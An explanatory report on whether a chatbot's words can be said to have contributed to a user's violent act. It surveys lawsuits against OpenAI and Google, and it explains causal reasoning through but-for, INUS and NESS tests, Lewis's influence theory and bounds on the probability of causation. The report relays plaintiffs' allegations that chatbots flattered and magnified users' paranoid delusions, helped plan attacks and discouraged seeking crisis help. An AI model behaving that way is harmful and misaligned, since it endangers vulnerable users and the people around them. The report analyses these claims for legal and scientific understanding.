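# Establishing whether a chatbot's words contributed to a person's violent act

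## The question and the cases that raised it

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Since 2024, bereaved families, survivors and state governments have sued the companies behind these programs over suicides, psychotic episodes and, more recently, killings. In the disputes about killings, investigators find the killer's conversations with a chatbot, the victims' side argues that the chatbot's words helped bring about the act, and the company denies it. The two sides disagree about what the person would have done if the conversation had gone differently or never taken place, which no transcript records.

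Three cases dominate the argument. In Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. It alleges that ChatGPT endorsed Soelberg's paranoid delusions and built a conspiracy theory around his mother, according to *artificial intelligence*, a page where the estate's law firm, Edelson, describes its cases.

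In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, who has pleaded not guilty. The widow of one of the dead is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised Ikner on how to carry out the attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, at her home and at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed herself. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and she had opened another.

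The latest dated total of such suits comes from Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, who counted more than 50 against OpenAI as of 4 September 2026. That total covers every kind of alleged harm to users and the people around them, including suicides and breakdowns as well as killings. It is also a poor guide to how often chatbot use and killings occur together, because 37 of the suits concern one attack and one person's chat logs. Families and victims filed seven suits over that attack, at Tumbler Ridge, in April, and people who were present at the shooting filed thirty more on 2 September, as Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

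More cases have been filed since. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reviewed 13 complaints from one week in October: eight by state attorneys general, four on behalf of individuals who say ChatGPT harmed them, and a class action over children's data. One of the four individuals, James Gates, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*, 2026).

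As of 5 December 2026, none of these suits has a reported verdict. In September, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) described dozens of motions by OpenAI to have those cases thrown out. If the judge lets the cases go ahead, that won't be a finding about cause, because at that stage an American court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. In January, Google and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, settled a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, as *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (Axios, 2026) notes, but a settlement doesn't decide causation. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, 2026) describes two "victorious court battles against Big AI", but those verdicts were about social media platforms, not chatbots.

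So far, most of what the public knows about these conversations comes from plaintiffs' lawyers, who choose which lines to quote, from journalists citing unnamed sources, and from the companies' replies. On 3 December the judge in the Tumbler Ridge case ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

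Press reports about these suits tend to treat four different questions as one. Did the chatbot's words contribute to the act? Could the company have foreseen an act of this kind? Did the company have a duty to do something about it? Is the company to blame?

Whether a chatbot's words contributed to a violent act and whether the company is to blame are separate questions. Suppose a chatbot gives a man the correct bus times, and he takes the bus across town and kills someone. The reply contributed only by helping him get there, and nobody could have foreseen what he would do with it. Now suppose a user describes a planned attack in detail, the chatbot refuses to help and urges him to talk to someone, and employees who read the exchange do nothing. The chatbot's words may have contributed nothing, but the company may still deserve a good deal of blame.

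OpenAI's responses to the Florida State shooting address several of these questions. On contribution, a spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers with information widely available on the internet, and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful. In court, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These arguments about foreseeability and duty could both succeed even if the answers had helped the shooter a great deal. OpenAI also raises a free-speech defence, which the widow disputes in a filing covered by Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That defence concerns whether the law may hold the company liable for the words, whatever they caused.

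The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also make more than one kind of claim. Their first suits allege that ChatGPT, and in particular the model GPT-4o, played a crucial role in the events, as Michigan Public (2026) reported in April. That is a claim about contribution, but much of the detail in the later complaints is about what OpenAI knew. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the plaintiffs say that an automated system flagged the account some eight months before the attack, that a safety team recommended referring the logs to the police, and that company leaders overruled the team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. His apology does not concede that ChatGPT's words played any part in the killings, since he could owe the same apology even if they had played none.

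This report is about whether a chatbot's words contributed to a person's violent act. The answer doesn't depend on what a company knew or what the law required, so psychiatry and epidemiology can be relevant to it.

### How words could contribute

A conversation could help bring about a violent act in at least four ways. Plaintiffs have alleged all of them, though not always in cases where the user harmed someone else.

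A chatbot could give a person the idea of committing a violent act. A father suing Google alleges roughly this, saying that Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. To test the allegation, one would want to know whether the son had considered anything similar before the conversations began.

A chatbot could also strengthen a belief or resolve that the person already had. The Connecticut suit depends mainly on this route. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* quotes the estate's claim that ChatGPT "validated and magnified" the son's beliefs. Plaintiffs in twelve California cases that a court has grouped together make a similar claim about delusions, but the harms they allege are psychological injury and suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions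 Against OpenAI* (2026). The route is plausible because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It is also hard to test, because the belief came first and might have hardened without the chatbot.

The Florida State and Gates suits both allege that ChatGPT also contributed information, by supplying facts or advice that went into a plan. OpenAI's point about public sources is strongest against this kind of claim, but it doesn't settle the question, because the person might not have looked for, found and trusted the same information elsewhere.

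Finally, a chatbot could discourage someone from getting help, or from talking to a friend who might have stepped in. The plainest allegation of this comes from a suicide case. *AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, a guide by the plaintiffs' law firm Morgan & Morgan, reports a family's claim that a chatbot told a young woman that crisis hotlines "feel downright dangerous". OpenAI asserts the opposite about the two shootings that preceded Florida's suit against the company. It told the Associated Press that its models repeatedly encouraged the individuals to seek support in the real world (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). A long chat record could easily contain both kinds of reply.

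The state attorneys general also allege that ChatGPT failed to discourage violence, which does not fit neatly into any of these routes. Whether that failure counts as a contribution depends on what it is compared with. A bland reply may have made no difference compared with having no chatbot at all, but a chatbot that argued back might have had a chance to stop the act.

A company's failure to warn the police is a separate issue from the effect of the chatbot's words, though the same complaint often contains both. The alleged cause in a failure to warn is a decision by the company's staff, which the user may never learn of. Whether that decision mattered depends on what the police would have done with a report: whether they would have visited, whether they had grounds to seize a weapon, and whether a visit would have changed anything. Whether the words mattered depends on what the user would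 have thought and done after a different conversation. The evidence about the failure to warn is mostly internal company messages and police practice, while the evidence about the words is the chat record and the rest of the person's life. A plaintiff can win on the failure to warn even if there was nothing wrong with the chatbot's replies.

### Some vocabulary, with coffee

Arguments about cause rely on a few terms from statistics. The question of whether coffee in the evening keeps people awake illustrates all of them.

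The *exposure* is the thing whose effect is in question. Here it is the evening coffee, and in the chatbot cases it is the person's conversations with the chatbot. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the exposure had been absent or different. If Anna drinks coffee at nine and lies awake until three, the counterfactual is how she would have slept that same night without it. Nobody can observe that, because the night happened only once and she had the coffee. Every method for establishing cause therefore estimates the counterfactual from something else.

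The obvious approach is to compare people. Suppose that 42 of 100 people who drank coffee in the evening slept badly, compared with 18 of 100 people who didn't drink it. The *risk ratio* is the risk of the outcome among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. Here it is 42 per cent divided by 18 per cent, or about 2.3, so the coffee drinkers were more than twice as likely to sleep badly.

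Deadlines could explain this difference even if coffee had no effect on sleep. Suppose that 80 of the drinkers had a deadline the next morning, compared with only 20 of the others. Suppose also that, whatever they drink, half of people with a deadline sleep badly and a tenth of everyone else does. We would then expect 40 plus 2 bad nights among the drinkers and 10 plus 8 among the rest, which are exactly the numbers above. The deadline is a *confounder*, a factor that makes both the exposure and the outcome more likely, and here it accounts for the entire risk ratio.

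The most important confounder in the chatbot cases is a developing mental illness. Emerging psychosis may lead a man both to talk to a chatbot through the night and to turn violent. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist whom Frances interviewed, compared the problem to the long debate over cannabis and psychosis. He expected the companies to argue first that heavy use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. That may be true in some cases, but the illness and the conversations could also intensify each other. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities simply by comparing users with non-users.

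The *base rate* is how common something is in the whole population. Among the 200 people above, 60 slept badly, so the base rate of bad nights is 30 per cent. Base rates matter here because using a chatbot is common and killing is very rare. Some people who kill will have used a chatbot recently simply because so many people have. Finding chatbot conversations on a killer's phone is therefore weak evidence on its own that the chatbot contributed to the killing, though the content of those conversations may be much stronger evidence.

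The last term is the *natural experiment*, an event outside people's control that changes their exposure almost as randomly as a coin toss would. Suppose a supplier mistakenly delivers decaffeinated beans to half the cafés in town, and no one notices for a week. People with deadlines are then about as likely to get one kind of coffee as the other, so a difference in sleep between the two groups of drinkers points to the caffeine. A long chatbot outage that hit some regions but not others might allow a similar comparison, but it would have to affect enough people for a rare outcome to show up, which is unlikely with killings.

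### When no one states an intent

Some chat records make the causal question look easy. If a user announces a plan and the chatbot improves it, or if the chatbot proposes the violence itself, a reader can at least point to the exchange that is supposed to have mattered. (It may still not have mattered. A determined person could have gone ahead regardless.)

A *record without stated intent* is a chat record in which the user announces no violent plan and the model urges none. In a hypothetical case, a man spends four months telling a chatbot that his neighbour is watching him. The chatbot sympathises, agrees that the noises he describes sound deliberate, and suggests that he keep a log. Neither mentions harming anyone, and in the fifth month he kills the neighbour.

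This is the hardest case, partly because the man's silence about violence has several explanations. He may have had no violent intention during the conversations and formed one later for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. He may have had one and concealed it. Or the intention may have grown out of the belief that the conversations were reinforcing, without his ever stating it. Each explanation has different implications for the chatbot's role, but all three could leave the same text.

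The other difficulty is that the text is ordinary. Many people complain to chatbots about their neighbours and get sympathy, and hardly any of them go on to kill. A reader who knows about the killing will see menace in lines that would have looked dull the week before. Such lines don't establish that there was a plan, though plaintiffs are tempted to read them as a disguised one. Nor does the lack of a plan prove that the words were harmless, as companies are tempted to argue, since a reply can strengthen a delusion without containing a violent word. These are also the cases in which contribution and foreseeability can differ most, because the conversations might have made a real difference to what the man did without giving anyone who read them at the time a reason to expect it.

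## What it means for words to contribute to an act

A company that says a killer would have acted anyway is assuming that a chatbot's words caused a killing only if the killing would not have happened without them. Lawyers call something that meets this standard a *but-for cause*. The standard works well for most everyday questions, but it gives odd results when a person could have found encouragement in more than one place, as almost anyone with a phone can.

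An invented case shows where it goes wrong. Owen, a builder, lost his firm two years ago and blames his former partner, Reed. In February he starts writing to a chatbot most nights. The chatbot agrees that Reed set out to ruin him and welcomes each new suspicion as a discovery. By May Owen is certain of the plot, and he kills Reed. Suppose that Owen acted because he had become certain, and that if no one had agreed with him he would have gone on brooding for years. (In a real case these would be the very facts in dispute. Here we can simply assume them.)

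On these facts, the chatbot's agreement was a but-for cause of the killing, as were Owen's grudge and Reed's presence at home that evening. An event has many but-for causes, and something can be one of them without being the main one.

### Two cases the but-for test gets wrong

Now suppose that Owen also spent those nights on an online forum for people whose business partners had cheated them, and that its members agreed with him just as warmly. Either the chatbot or the forum alone would have made him certain by May, so neither is a cause under the but-for test, although something plainly made him certain. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house when either would have been enough. The legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016) discuss this example at length in *Causation*.

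Suppose instead that Owen never visited the forum, but would have turned to it, or to another company's chatbot, if his own had disagreed with him, and would have been just as certain by May. By the but-for test, his chatbot again didn't contribute. That result is even harder to accept here, because nothing else had convinced him. This pattern is called *preemption*: one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it otherwise. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) describes two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent other men if they hadn't done the job, yet nobody concludes that Smith and Jones didn't cause the crime.

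So "he would have found it elsewhere" doesn't show that the chatbot's words contributed nothing. It may still matter a good deal, because if it's true, changing that one chatbot would not have saved Reed. Wright and Puppe say that legal responsibility may be limited when the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway, and they complain that people often confuse this limit with the test for causation.

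### Completing a sufficient set

Mackie's revision uses the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, since the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no sprinkler overhead. But it was part of a set of conditions that were sufficient together, and the others would not have been sufficient without it. Mackie called the short circuit "an insufficient but necessary part" of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient, hence the acronym INUS.

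In symbols, the outcome P happens exactly when (A and X) or Y. In Owen's case, P is the killing and A is the chatbot's agreement. X is everything else that had to accompany that agreement, such as the grudge, his isolation and no one stepping in. Y is all the other combinations of conditions that would have led him to kill Reed. Neither A nor X is enough alone. Saying that A caused P therefore means that A and X were both present and no combination in Y was.

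This resolves the case in which the forum was only a backup. The forum could have led to the killing only if Owen had gone to it, and he never did, so that combination was incomplete and the chatbot's agreement was the cause. It doesn't settle the case in which he used both, because then both combinations were complete. Mackie accepted this limit. He thought that if two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, we hesitate to say that either one caused the death, and we're free to decide how to extend the word "cause".

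Wright (1985) did extend it, in *Causation in Tort Law*. Building on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, he proposed the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. Unlike Mackie, Wright lets us leave the rival out of the set. The chatbot's agreement, the grudge and the isolation make a sufficient set without the forum, and the agreement is necessary to that set. The forum, the grudge and the isolation make another such set, so both the agreement and the forum are causes. A forum that Owen never visited is not a cause, just as a second fire is not a cause if it arrives after the house has burned down.

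Under the NESS test, an influence can also count as a cause even if it was too weak to produce the result alone. If three people vote for a motion that needs two votes, Wright and Puppe count each vote as a cause of its passing. By the same reasoning, if the chatbot, the forum and Owen's brother each provided half the persuasion he needed, all three contributed.

But Wright and Puppe, two leading defenders of the NESS approach, disagree about a case that matters more here. One voter has enough votes to carry the motion alone, another has half as many, and both vote yes. Wright counts the smaller voter's votes as a cause and Puppe doesn't. If Owen's illness had already made him certain and he didn't need the chatbot's agreement, his case would look a lot like this one. A company would say the chatbot's replies were surplus, and Wright and Puppe would not agree on whether a surplus contribution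 counts as a cause.

Votes are an easy example because they add up and everyone knows how many the motion needs. Nobody knows which combination of grudge, isolation and agreement is sufficient for a killing, and there may be no such combination, only ones that make it more likely. Mackie answers part of this worry by arguing that we can have good reason to say the short circuit caused the fire without being able to list the other conditions. That seems right, but it depends on our having seen many short circuits and many fires. INUS and NESS clarify what a claim about Owen means, but they don't provide evidence for it.

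### Whether, when and how

In *Causation as Influence*, the philosopher David Lewis (2000) proposed an alternative to the but-for test. In one example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. Her throw fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken a moment later without it. Lewis instead considered a range of small changes to each throw. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or thrown sooner, the bottle would have broken differently, but the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. On this account, one event *influences* another if changes in whether, when and how the first happens would have led to changes in whether, when and how the second happens.

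Owen's chatbot easily passes this test, even though he could have turned to the forum instead. If the chatbot had told him in April that Reed was about to move abroad, he might have acted then. If it had dwelt on the firm's accountant, he might have fixated on the accountant. Changes to the forum would have made no difference, because he never read it.

Another of Lewis's examples is more useful for the version in which Owen used both the forum and the chatbot. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. They were obeying the major, because if the major had shouted "Retreat!" they would have retreated, whatever the sergeant said. An investigator could look for any week when people on the forum told Owen to be patient and the chatbot did not, and see which he followed.

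Some backup causes are so reliable that no change to the actual cause would alter the result. Lewis discusses Harry Frankfurt's story of a neuroscientist who will take control of Jones's brain if Jones is about to do anything other than what the neuroscientist wants. Jones does it unprompted, so the neuroscientist never intervenes. Lewis traces influence one step at a time, from Jones's first state of mind to a later one and from there to the act, and concludes that the idle neuroscientist doesn't make the act any less Jones's own. Philosophers still dispute how well Lewis's influence theory accounts for such stories. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, points out that two prominent counterexamples to the theory have very much the same structure.

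Influence comes in degrees, so we can ignore very small influences when we say what caused an event. Lewis made this point in reply to an objection he raised himself, that if influence is causation, almost everything is a cause. His example was a distant planet whose gravity very slightly shifts Suzy's rock. We can ignore the planet, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. Owen's phone battery also influenced when Reed died, because the phone needed charging that evening and Owen left ten minutes late. But changes to the chatbot's replies would have altered far more about the killing than changes to the battery.

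This reply is reasonable, but it needs a good account of degrees, and Goh (2020) argues in *Degrees of Causation* that Lewis's theory doesn't have one. Wright and Puppe object to describing the outcome in finer detail at all. They say that with enough detail, anything becomes a cause, including the hat the victim was wearing. The injury that concerns a court is usually a death, not a death at a particular minute.

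It makes sense to keep the three answers separate. If a chatbot's replies led a man to commit a killing on Tuesday that he would otherwise have committed on Wednesday, they influenced the killing, but nobody should report that "the chatbot led him to kill".

### Causing violence and shaping its form

The distinction matters most for people who were already close to violence. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) applies it to mothers who kill a child while psychotic, with delusions about that child. Mohiyeddini proposes that the illness supplies the motive and often determines the victim, while a publicised crime that the mother has followed may supply the form of the killing (its method, sequence, setting and timing). He calls the model untested and says no direct evidence supports it for killings of this kind.

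It is useful here because it separates two questions: whether exposure to such stories increases the number of killings, and whether exposure changes the form of killings that do happen. Someone could show that a story shaped every detail of an act and still have no evidence that the act would not have happened without it.

Mohiyeddini also argues that resemblance between a story and an act is weak evidence that the story influenced even the form of the act, because a person with a delusion will seek out stories that match it. He asks instead for evidence of a change, dated to after the exposure, that the earlier illness doesn't explain. He cites the case of Andrea Yates, who killed her five children in Texas in 2001, as a caution. At her trial, the prosecution's expert testified that a television drama had recently shown a mother killing her children and being acquitted, and prosecutors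 suggested that Yates had copied it. The jury convicted her, but no such episode existed, and an appeal court reversed the conviction in 2005. A second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity.

It would be a mistake to apply the model to chatbots unchanged. It assumes that vulnerability leads people to the exposure and that the exposure does not change the vulnerability. That may be a fair simplification for television, but a chatbot responds to its user. The Adams estate alleges that a chatbot's responses magnified a man's delusions, an effect that the model leaves out.

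The form of an act, including its timing, can also matter. Mohiyeddini accepts that information about whether an act is feasible, or what would follow from it, can change a person's urgency or inhibition. The timing of an attack on a public place determines who is there, so if it had happened at a different time, someone who was there by chance and died could have survived, which matters to their family.

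### Compared with what?

The claim "Owen would not have killed Reed if the conversation had been different" is incomplete until someone says how the conversation would have been different. The alternative they choose is the *comparison condition*, and whether the claim is true can depend entirely on that choice.

In the simplest version of the case, there is no forum. Without a chatbot, Owen would have kept brooding and Reed would be alive. Suppose, though, that if the chatbot had refused to discuss Reed, Owen would have taken the refusal as proof that Reed had got to the company as well, and would have killed him in March. Compared with that refusal, the agreeable chatbot delayed the killing by two months. With only a search engine, Owen would have found the same facts about the firm's accounts, but he would never have become certain, because no one would have told him he was right. Compared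 with a search engine, then, the chatbot made a difference only by agreeing with Owen, not by giving him information.

A chatbot's refusal can contribute to a violent act, even though refusals presumably discourage violence more often than they provoke it. Lewis warns against confusing what generally promotes an outcome with what caused it on one occasion.

The parties to the real disputes often leave their comparison unstated. OpenAI's point about public sources in the Florida State case implies a comparison with a search engine, while the attorneys general's complaint implies one with a chatbot that argued back. Both sides could be right. (Lewis is happy to count a failure to act as a cause, but he admits that there are then far more such causes than anyone would want to mention. If the chatbot's failure to argue with Owen was a cause, so was his brother's failure to ring him.)

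Mackie noticed a related ambiguity. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "Why did he develop it now and not earlier?", and the answer may be a dose of radiation. It may also mean "Why did he develop it when other men with the same exposure did not?", and then the answer can't be the radiation, because they all had it. Similarly, if the question is why Owen killed this May and not in the two years before, the answer may be the chatbot. If the question is why he killed when countless other users got equally agreeable replies and did not, the answer will be something about Owen. A company and a family could easily argue past each other by answering different questions.

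Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, argue that choosing what to compare the real world with may be a matter of policy as much as of science. Their example is a series of lawsuits in which governments sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. The companies could argue that smokers save the health service money by dying early. That might be true compared with a world in which those people didn't smoke and lived longer. Courts have usually refused to hear this argument, and instead compare the real world with an imaginary one in which everyone lives exactly as long as they did, but in better health. Data could not have settled which comparison to use. The courts chose theirs because they decided that a company should not benefit from its customers' early deaths.

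The same reasoning applies to chatbots. An expert who compares Owen's conversations with those of a chatbot that would have challenged him is partly taking a view about what a company ought to provide, while one who compares them with using a search engine is treating a chatbot as another way of looking things up. These policy judgments affect only the choice of comparison. Once that is fixed, what Owen would have done is a question of fact, even if it's hard to answer. An expert who picks the comparison after reading the chat logs can get almost any result, so it's better to state it beforehand, and better still to give answers for several comparisons.

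### Does a free choice break the chain?

Even if the chatbot's replies made Owen certain, he still chose to kill. Some people therefore think the chatbot's words did not contribute to the death. They argue that Owen's choice was free, deliberate and informed, and that such a choice breaks the causal chain between anything earlier and the death.

The argument comes from Hart and Honoré. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critique of their doctrine in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, quotes their principle that a "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention by a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. This is a weaker conclusion than that the first person did not contribute to the act. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who championed the doctrine, meant it as a rule for assigning responsibility. He said it was not "a scientific theory about the universe", since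 researchers can and do study what influences human behaviour.

Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, describes Hart and Honoré as dividing the factors necessary for an outcome into those that count as causes for legal purposes and those that don't. On that description, the rule excludes only factors that made a difference, so it can't show that the chatbot's words made none. In ordinary life, too, a person can act freely and still be influenced. For example, a patient who freely takes a doctor's advice would have done something else without it.

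The argument is still very appealing, and Summers offers a reason in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*. He finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's view that people give special weight to choices when they identify causes. Nearly everyone would name Owen as *the* cause of Reed's death, but they could also believe that the chatbot contributed.

Courts don't apply the rule consistently either. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses a police officer who fired at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a shield. The officer acted deliberately enough to be civilly liable for negligence, yet his shot did not break the chain of causation between the suspect and the death.

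The remaining premise is that the choice was free, deliberate and informed. This may well be true of a sane man who wants someone dead and asks a chatbot for facts. It is much less certain when the chatbot has misled him. If Owen is sane but the chatbot has wrongly told him that the firm's accounts prove Reed robbed him, the chatbot has misinformed him about his reason for acting.

Now suppose that the plot never existed and Owen's belief in it is a delusion, part of a developing psychosis. He may still plan carefully and choose deliberately, since, as Mohiyeddini notes, psychosis doesn't remove all capacity for practical reasoning. But Williams required a sound mind and full knowledge of what one is doing, and a severely deluded man may have neither. If so, his choice doesn't break the causal chain under the doctrine.

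This defeats the company's argument but doesn't prove the family's. If Owen's delusion was already complete in January, before he first wrote to the chatbot, his choice was just as uninformed and the chatbot may have added nothing. A psychiatrist's finding that he was psychotic in May fits that history, but it also fits one in which a passing suspicion hardened over three months of the chatbot agreeing with him. To tell which happened, someone has to establish what he believed in January and how firmly.

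## From a group's risk to one person's case

Nobody can observe what Owen would have done that spring without the chatbot. Researchers can only count how often people like him become violent with and without one. Those counts help show how chatbots affect people in general, but even perfect counts can only partly tell a family whether a chatbot had that effect on him.

Dawid and colleagues, who gave the earlier tobacco example, illustrate the gap with Ann, who has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. In a large, well-run trial, 30 per cent of people who took aspirin recovered within half an hour, compared with 12 per cent of those who didn't. If Ann is like the people in the trial, these results are all she needs to decide, and she should take the aspirin.

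Now suppose she has taken the aspirin and her headache has gone. The aspirin may have cured her, or she may be one of the people who would have recovered anyway, and the trial can't show which. Both events have already happened, so there is nothing left to predict, and the only uncertainty is whether the aspirin caused her recovery.

*General causation* means that an exposure can produce an outcome in people, while *specific causation* means that it did so in a particular person. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the difference with a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court decided that the women had not established general causation for the three lower doses, though it was willing to consider the highest, and that they could not establish specific causation in either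 of two test cases.

An exposure can affect very few people and still be the most likely explanation when the outcome occurs. Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, consider a 20-year-old who is deciding whether to have a particular Covid-19 vaccine. His chance of developing myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, within 28 days of vaccination is about 3 in 10,000. For another 20-year-old who had the vaccine and did develop myocarditis, they estimate a probability of at least 97 per cent that the vaccine caused it. So a chatbot company can't answer a bereaved family by pointing out that very few of its users kill anyone.

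### The probability of causation

The 97 per cent is a *probability of causation* (PC), the probability that an exposed person who had the outcome would not have had it without the exposure. It uses the but-for test, so it has the same problem with backup causes, such as the forum Owen could have turned to.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) calculate Ann's PC in *The Probability of Causation* by imagining 100 people like her and sorting them by what would happen to each with aspirin and without it. The number who would recover only with aspirin is x. The trial supplies the totals in the table below, and the other cells follow from x.

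| | Would not recover without aspirin | Would recover without aspirin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover with aspirin | x | 30 − x | 30 |
| Would not recover with aspirin | 88 − x | x − 18 | 70 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

No cell can contain fewer than zero people, so x must be at least 18 and at most 30. Of the 30 people who recover with aspirin, x recover because of it, so the PC is x/30. It therefore lies between 18/30, or 0.60, and 1.

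A bigger trial would not narrow this range, because no trial can observe the same headache both with and without aspirin. The trial would give the same results whether aspirin cures 18 people and makes no difference to anyone else (x = 18) or cures 30 people but stops 12 others from recovering (x = 30).

The same reasoning gives a general formula, where RR is the risk ratio:

1 − 1/RR ≤ PC ≤ P(no outcome if unexposed) / P(outcome if exposed)

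The lower bound is 0 if the left side is negative, and the upper bound is 1 if the right side is more than 1. For Ann, the risk ratio is 30/12, or 2.5, so the lower bound is 1 − 1/2.5, or 0.60. The right side is 88/30, or nearly 3, so the upper bound is 1.

### When the outcome is rare

Suppose that 5 of every 100,000 chatbot users kill someone in a given year, and 4 of every 100,000 otherwise similar people who don't use chatbots do. These rates are invented (a later section covers the real estimates). The risk ratio is 1.25, so the lower bound is 1 − 1/1.25, or 0.20. The right side of the formula is 99,996 divided by 5, or about 20,000, so the upper bound is 1.

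At the bottom of this range, chatbots caused one of the five killings, and the other four would have happened anyway. At the top, chatbots caused all five and also stopped four other people from killing. Both versions produce five killings among users and four among non-users.

As Dawid and colleagues note, the upper bound falls below 1 only if the two risks add up to more than 100 per cent. Otherwise, everyone who has the outcome when exposed could be someone who would not have had it without the exposure. Here, 99,996 people in 100,000 would not kill without a chatbot, and all five who kill with one could be among them. So for an outcome as rare as killing, a study that records only who used a chatbot and who killed can never rule out that a chatbot caused a particular user's act.

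That is true even if chatbot users are less violent than other people. If the rates were reversed, with four killings per 100,000 users and five per 100,000 non-users, the PC could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Chatbots would be preventing killings on balance, but they could still have caused all four killings by users.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that bounds of this kind are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. Their proof covers exposures that are either present or absent. Chatbot use has more than two categories, because the alternative could be a search engine or a chatbot that refuses, but Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, have now proved sharp bounds for exposures and outcomes with any number of categories. Bounds that rest on no assumptions about how the data arose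 are often too wide for practical decisions, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) acknowledges. To narrow them, one has to know or assume something about how the exposure works.

### Could a chatbot prevent a killing?

The range would shrink to one number if using a chatbot never stopped anyone from killing. Statisticians call this assumption *monotonicity*, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". Under it, the four people in 100,000 who would have killed without a chatbot still kill with one, so chatbots caused one of the five killings and the PC is exactly 0.20. Tian and Pearl show that under this assumption, and with no confounding, the PC always equals its lower bound, 1 − 1/RR.

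Dawid and colleagues call monotonicity "a strong, perhaps overstrong, assumption". Data can refute it, for instance by showing a lower risk among the exposed, but can never confirm it, because it concerns what the same person would do with and without the exposure.

The assumption that exposure never prevents the outcome may be reasonable for a poison, but it's hard to believe of a conversation, because people sometimes talk each other out of things. OpenAI says that its models repeatedly encouraged two people later linked to shootings to seek support. If such advice ever works on anyone, the assumption is false. Assuming that chatbots almost never prevent a killing isn't enough either, because killings are so rare. If chatbots stop just one per 100,000 users, only three of the four killings that would have happened without them still happen. Chatbots must then have caused two of the five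 that happen with them, and the probability of causation (PC) doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. If they stop two, it is 0.60.

With the two rates fixed, the more killings the chatbot prevented, the more of the remaining ones it must have caused. This is awkward for both sides. The company gets the lowest figure, 0.20, only by maintaining that its chatbot never talked anyone out of killing, and a family that wants a higher figure has to argue that the chatbot prevented some killings.

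### The doubled-risk rule

If the risk ratio (RR) is above 2, then 1/RR is below one half and the probability of causation (PC) must be above 50 per cent. Some courts have used a doubled risk to test whether an exposure more likely than not caused the harm, and it does support that conclusion if there is no confounding.

But a risk ratio below 2 means only that the lower bound on the PC is below 50 per cent. The PC itself may be higher, and the invented killing rates, with a risk ratio of 1.25, are compatible with a PC of 0.9. In 1988 the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins distinguished two kinds of case. Excess cases are the extra ones that appear when people are exposed, and etiologic cases are all those to which the exposure contributed. "All excess cases are etiologic cases, but not vice versa," they wrote. In the killing example there is one excess case per 100,000 users, but there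 could be up to five etiologic ones. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complained that expert witnesses so often treated the excess share as the PC that the error had entered precedents and legislation.

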